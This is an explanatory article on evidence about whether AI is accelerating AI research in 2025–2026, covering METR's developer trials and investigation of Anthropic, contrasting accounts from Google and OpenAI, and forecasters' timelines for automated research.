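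In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a more realistic trial. They recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on large open-source projects the developers knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and even afterwards they believed it had saved 20%.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and published the first results in February 2026. This time AI seemed to save time, but the confidence intervals included the possibility of no effect.

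| Trial | Participants | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Freelancers on a small new program | −56% |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | Experienced developers on familiar projects | +19% |
| METR, 2026 | Developers returning from the 2025 trial | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| METR, 2026 | New recruits | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The newest figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back the tasks where they found it most useful. Some ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Better AI makes such trials harder to run, so they may never give a clear answer for the much stronger models of late 2026. The trials also measured ordinary programming, and faster programming doesn't translate directly into faster AI research.

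Companies can ask their researchers instead, but the 2025 trial shows how unreliable the answers may be. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's evidence in May 2026 and gave little weight to a staff survey, partly for this reason. It also criticized the survey's sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR then looked for better evidence inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them.

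The main measurement of Anthropic's progress uses the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, which includes models it hasn't released. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

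METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR admits that much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. The 80% figure is therefore the opinion of well-informed people, and others can't reproduce it.

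A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI has sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the argument in several steps:

1. AI progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If each normally contributes half and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
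2. Software progress needs both labor and computing for experiments. If they matter equally and only labor increases, labor has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so by now the increase may have to be about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, finds the agreement striking. But it is weak support, because programmers in the earlier trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. Kwa's estimate for coding alone, based on data from a few months earlier, is only 2.8 times.

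### Was it AI, more computing or a late start?

Cotra's second step assumes that Anthropic's computing for experiments didn't grow any faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts this. If AI suddenly gives researchers many more ideas to test, a company has a good reason to buy more chips to test them. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to:

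labor^0.55 × computing^0.45

In this formula, quadrupling the computing for experiments raises the rate of progress by a factor of 1.9, about as much as tripling the labor. After allowing for likely growth in computing for experiments, Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. His argument is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because companies use separate computing for experiments and training. But he infers the growth in computing for experiments partly from Anthropic's incentives, so the company's own figures could prove him wrong.

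If Tadepalli is right, a stall in computing would remove much of the acceleration.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration may have little to do with AI doing research. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025, perhaps because it was late in applying the same training method on a large scale. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

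This would explain why the acceleration shrinks to 1.4-fold when METR includes models from every developer. Even that figure may overstate recent acceleration, because METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, six months before the first reasoning models. If the industry improved by 6 points a year until September 2024 and by 14 points a year since, METR's method would show an acceleration of about 1.2-fold even though the pace had not changed since that September. METR suggests the gap could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less specialized for benchmarks than other companies' models.

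One year of scores is too little to decide between these explanations, but more data should help. If Anthropic was catching up, its scores should continue along the new, steeper line, whereas the line should keep getting steeper if AI is speeding up its own development and the effect is growing.

Anthropic's safety policy treats dramatic acceleration as a warning sign, defining it as overall progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high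 than too low.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

### Do Google's and OpenAI's accounts conflict with this?

At Google, however, AI does not seem to be significantly speeding up AI research as a whole. In October 2026, the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gave "no significant end-to-end acceleration" as its first finding on AI research. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady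 rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug the next models, and links it to Google's faster release schedule.

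Both statements could be true. AI might do much of the work on each new model while progress stays on its old trend, if the work has become harder or if people still take as long over the steps AI can't do. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster, if each one is a smaller improvement. "Recursive self-improvement" in Kavukcuoglu's loose sense needs only some help from AI, whereas an explosion requires that help to keep increasing the rate of progress. Even so, the interview alone gives a very different impression from the safety report, which at least describes what Google measured.

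OpenAI's account lies in between. In September, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI said that AI was "meaningfully accelerating" research, but that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

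In November, OpenAI published more data in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), whose title refers to its agents' still uneven performance. Faisal notes that OpenAI found the same weakness in judgment that METR did.

The three companies agree that AI does much of their coding while people still direct the research. They differ mainly on whether total progress has sped up, which may reflect real differences between the companies. Anthropic might use AI more effectively than Google, or it might have been catching up. Each company also measures progress on its own index and has commercial and political reasons to care how its progress looks. Independent measurements across the industry are therefore more trustworthy than any one company's account.

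### What forecasters expect

The findings about Anthropic surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude, the company's AI, to lead its research by mid-2027 and perhaps to do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

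Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he explains that the speed of progress in mathematics made him expect AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years. But mathematics is a weaker guide to work that depends on judgment, and METR's tests found that AI still falls short there.

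Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is more skeptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. His 2025 essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argues that extra AI researchers wouldn't be enough without more experiments and data.

The latest dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Their forecasts are easy to misread because each is about a different event.

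| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Claude does nearly all of Anthropic's research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
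| Experts | The same | Median 2050 |

Some of the disagreement is real. AI that matched the best experts in every field would be at least close to the institute's milestone, so Patel expects something similar nearly 20 years earlier than the typical superforecaster does. The true gap is even larger, because the institute's medians apply only if the milestone is reached this century. But its panel answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's investigation, and some members may since have changed their minds too.

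Erdil thinks an explosion within about two years is a serious possibility, but his median forecast for full automation is 2040. Either figure alone could mislead, because the first might suggest that he agrees with Patel and the second that he dismisses the risk.

Careful definitions help only partly. For a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR defined a threefold acceleration of AI progress in terms of "effective compute", which combines computing power with software efficiency. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports signs that some participants still understood the question differently.

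Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner than he did before, because it is already better at the work than he had realized and is improving faster. He has become only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow on a fixed supply of chips, a separate question that forecasts often combine with the first. In his view, Anthropic's experience rules out the strongest claims that a lack of computing for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, but it doesn't show that such a shortage won't appear later. Even the first conclusion may be too strong, because Anthropic's supply of chips was growing rapidly throughout.
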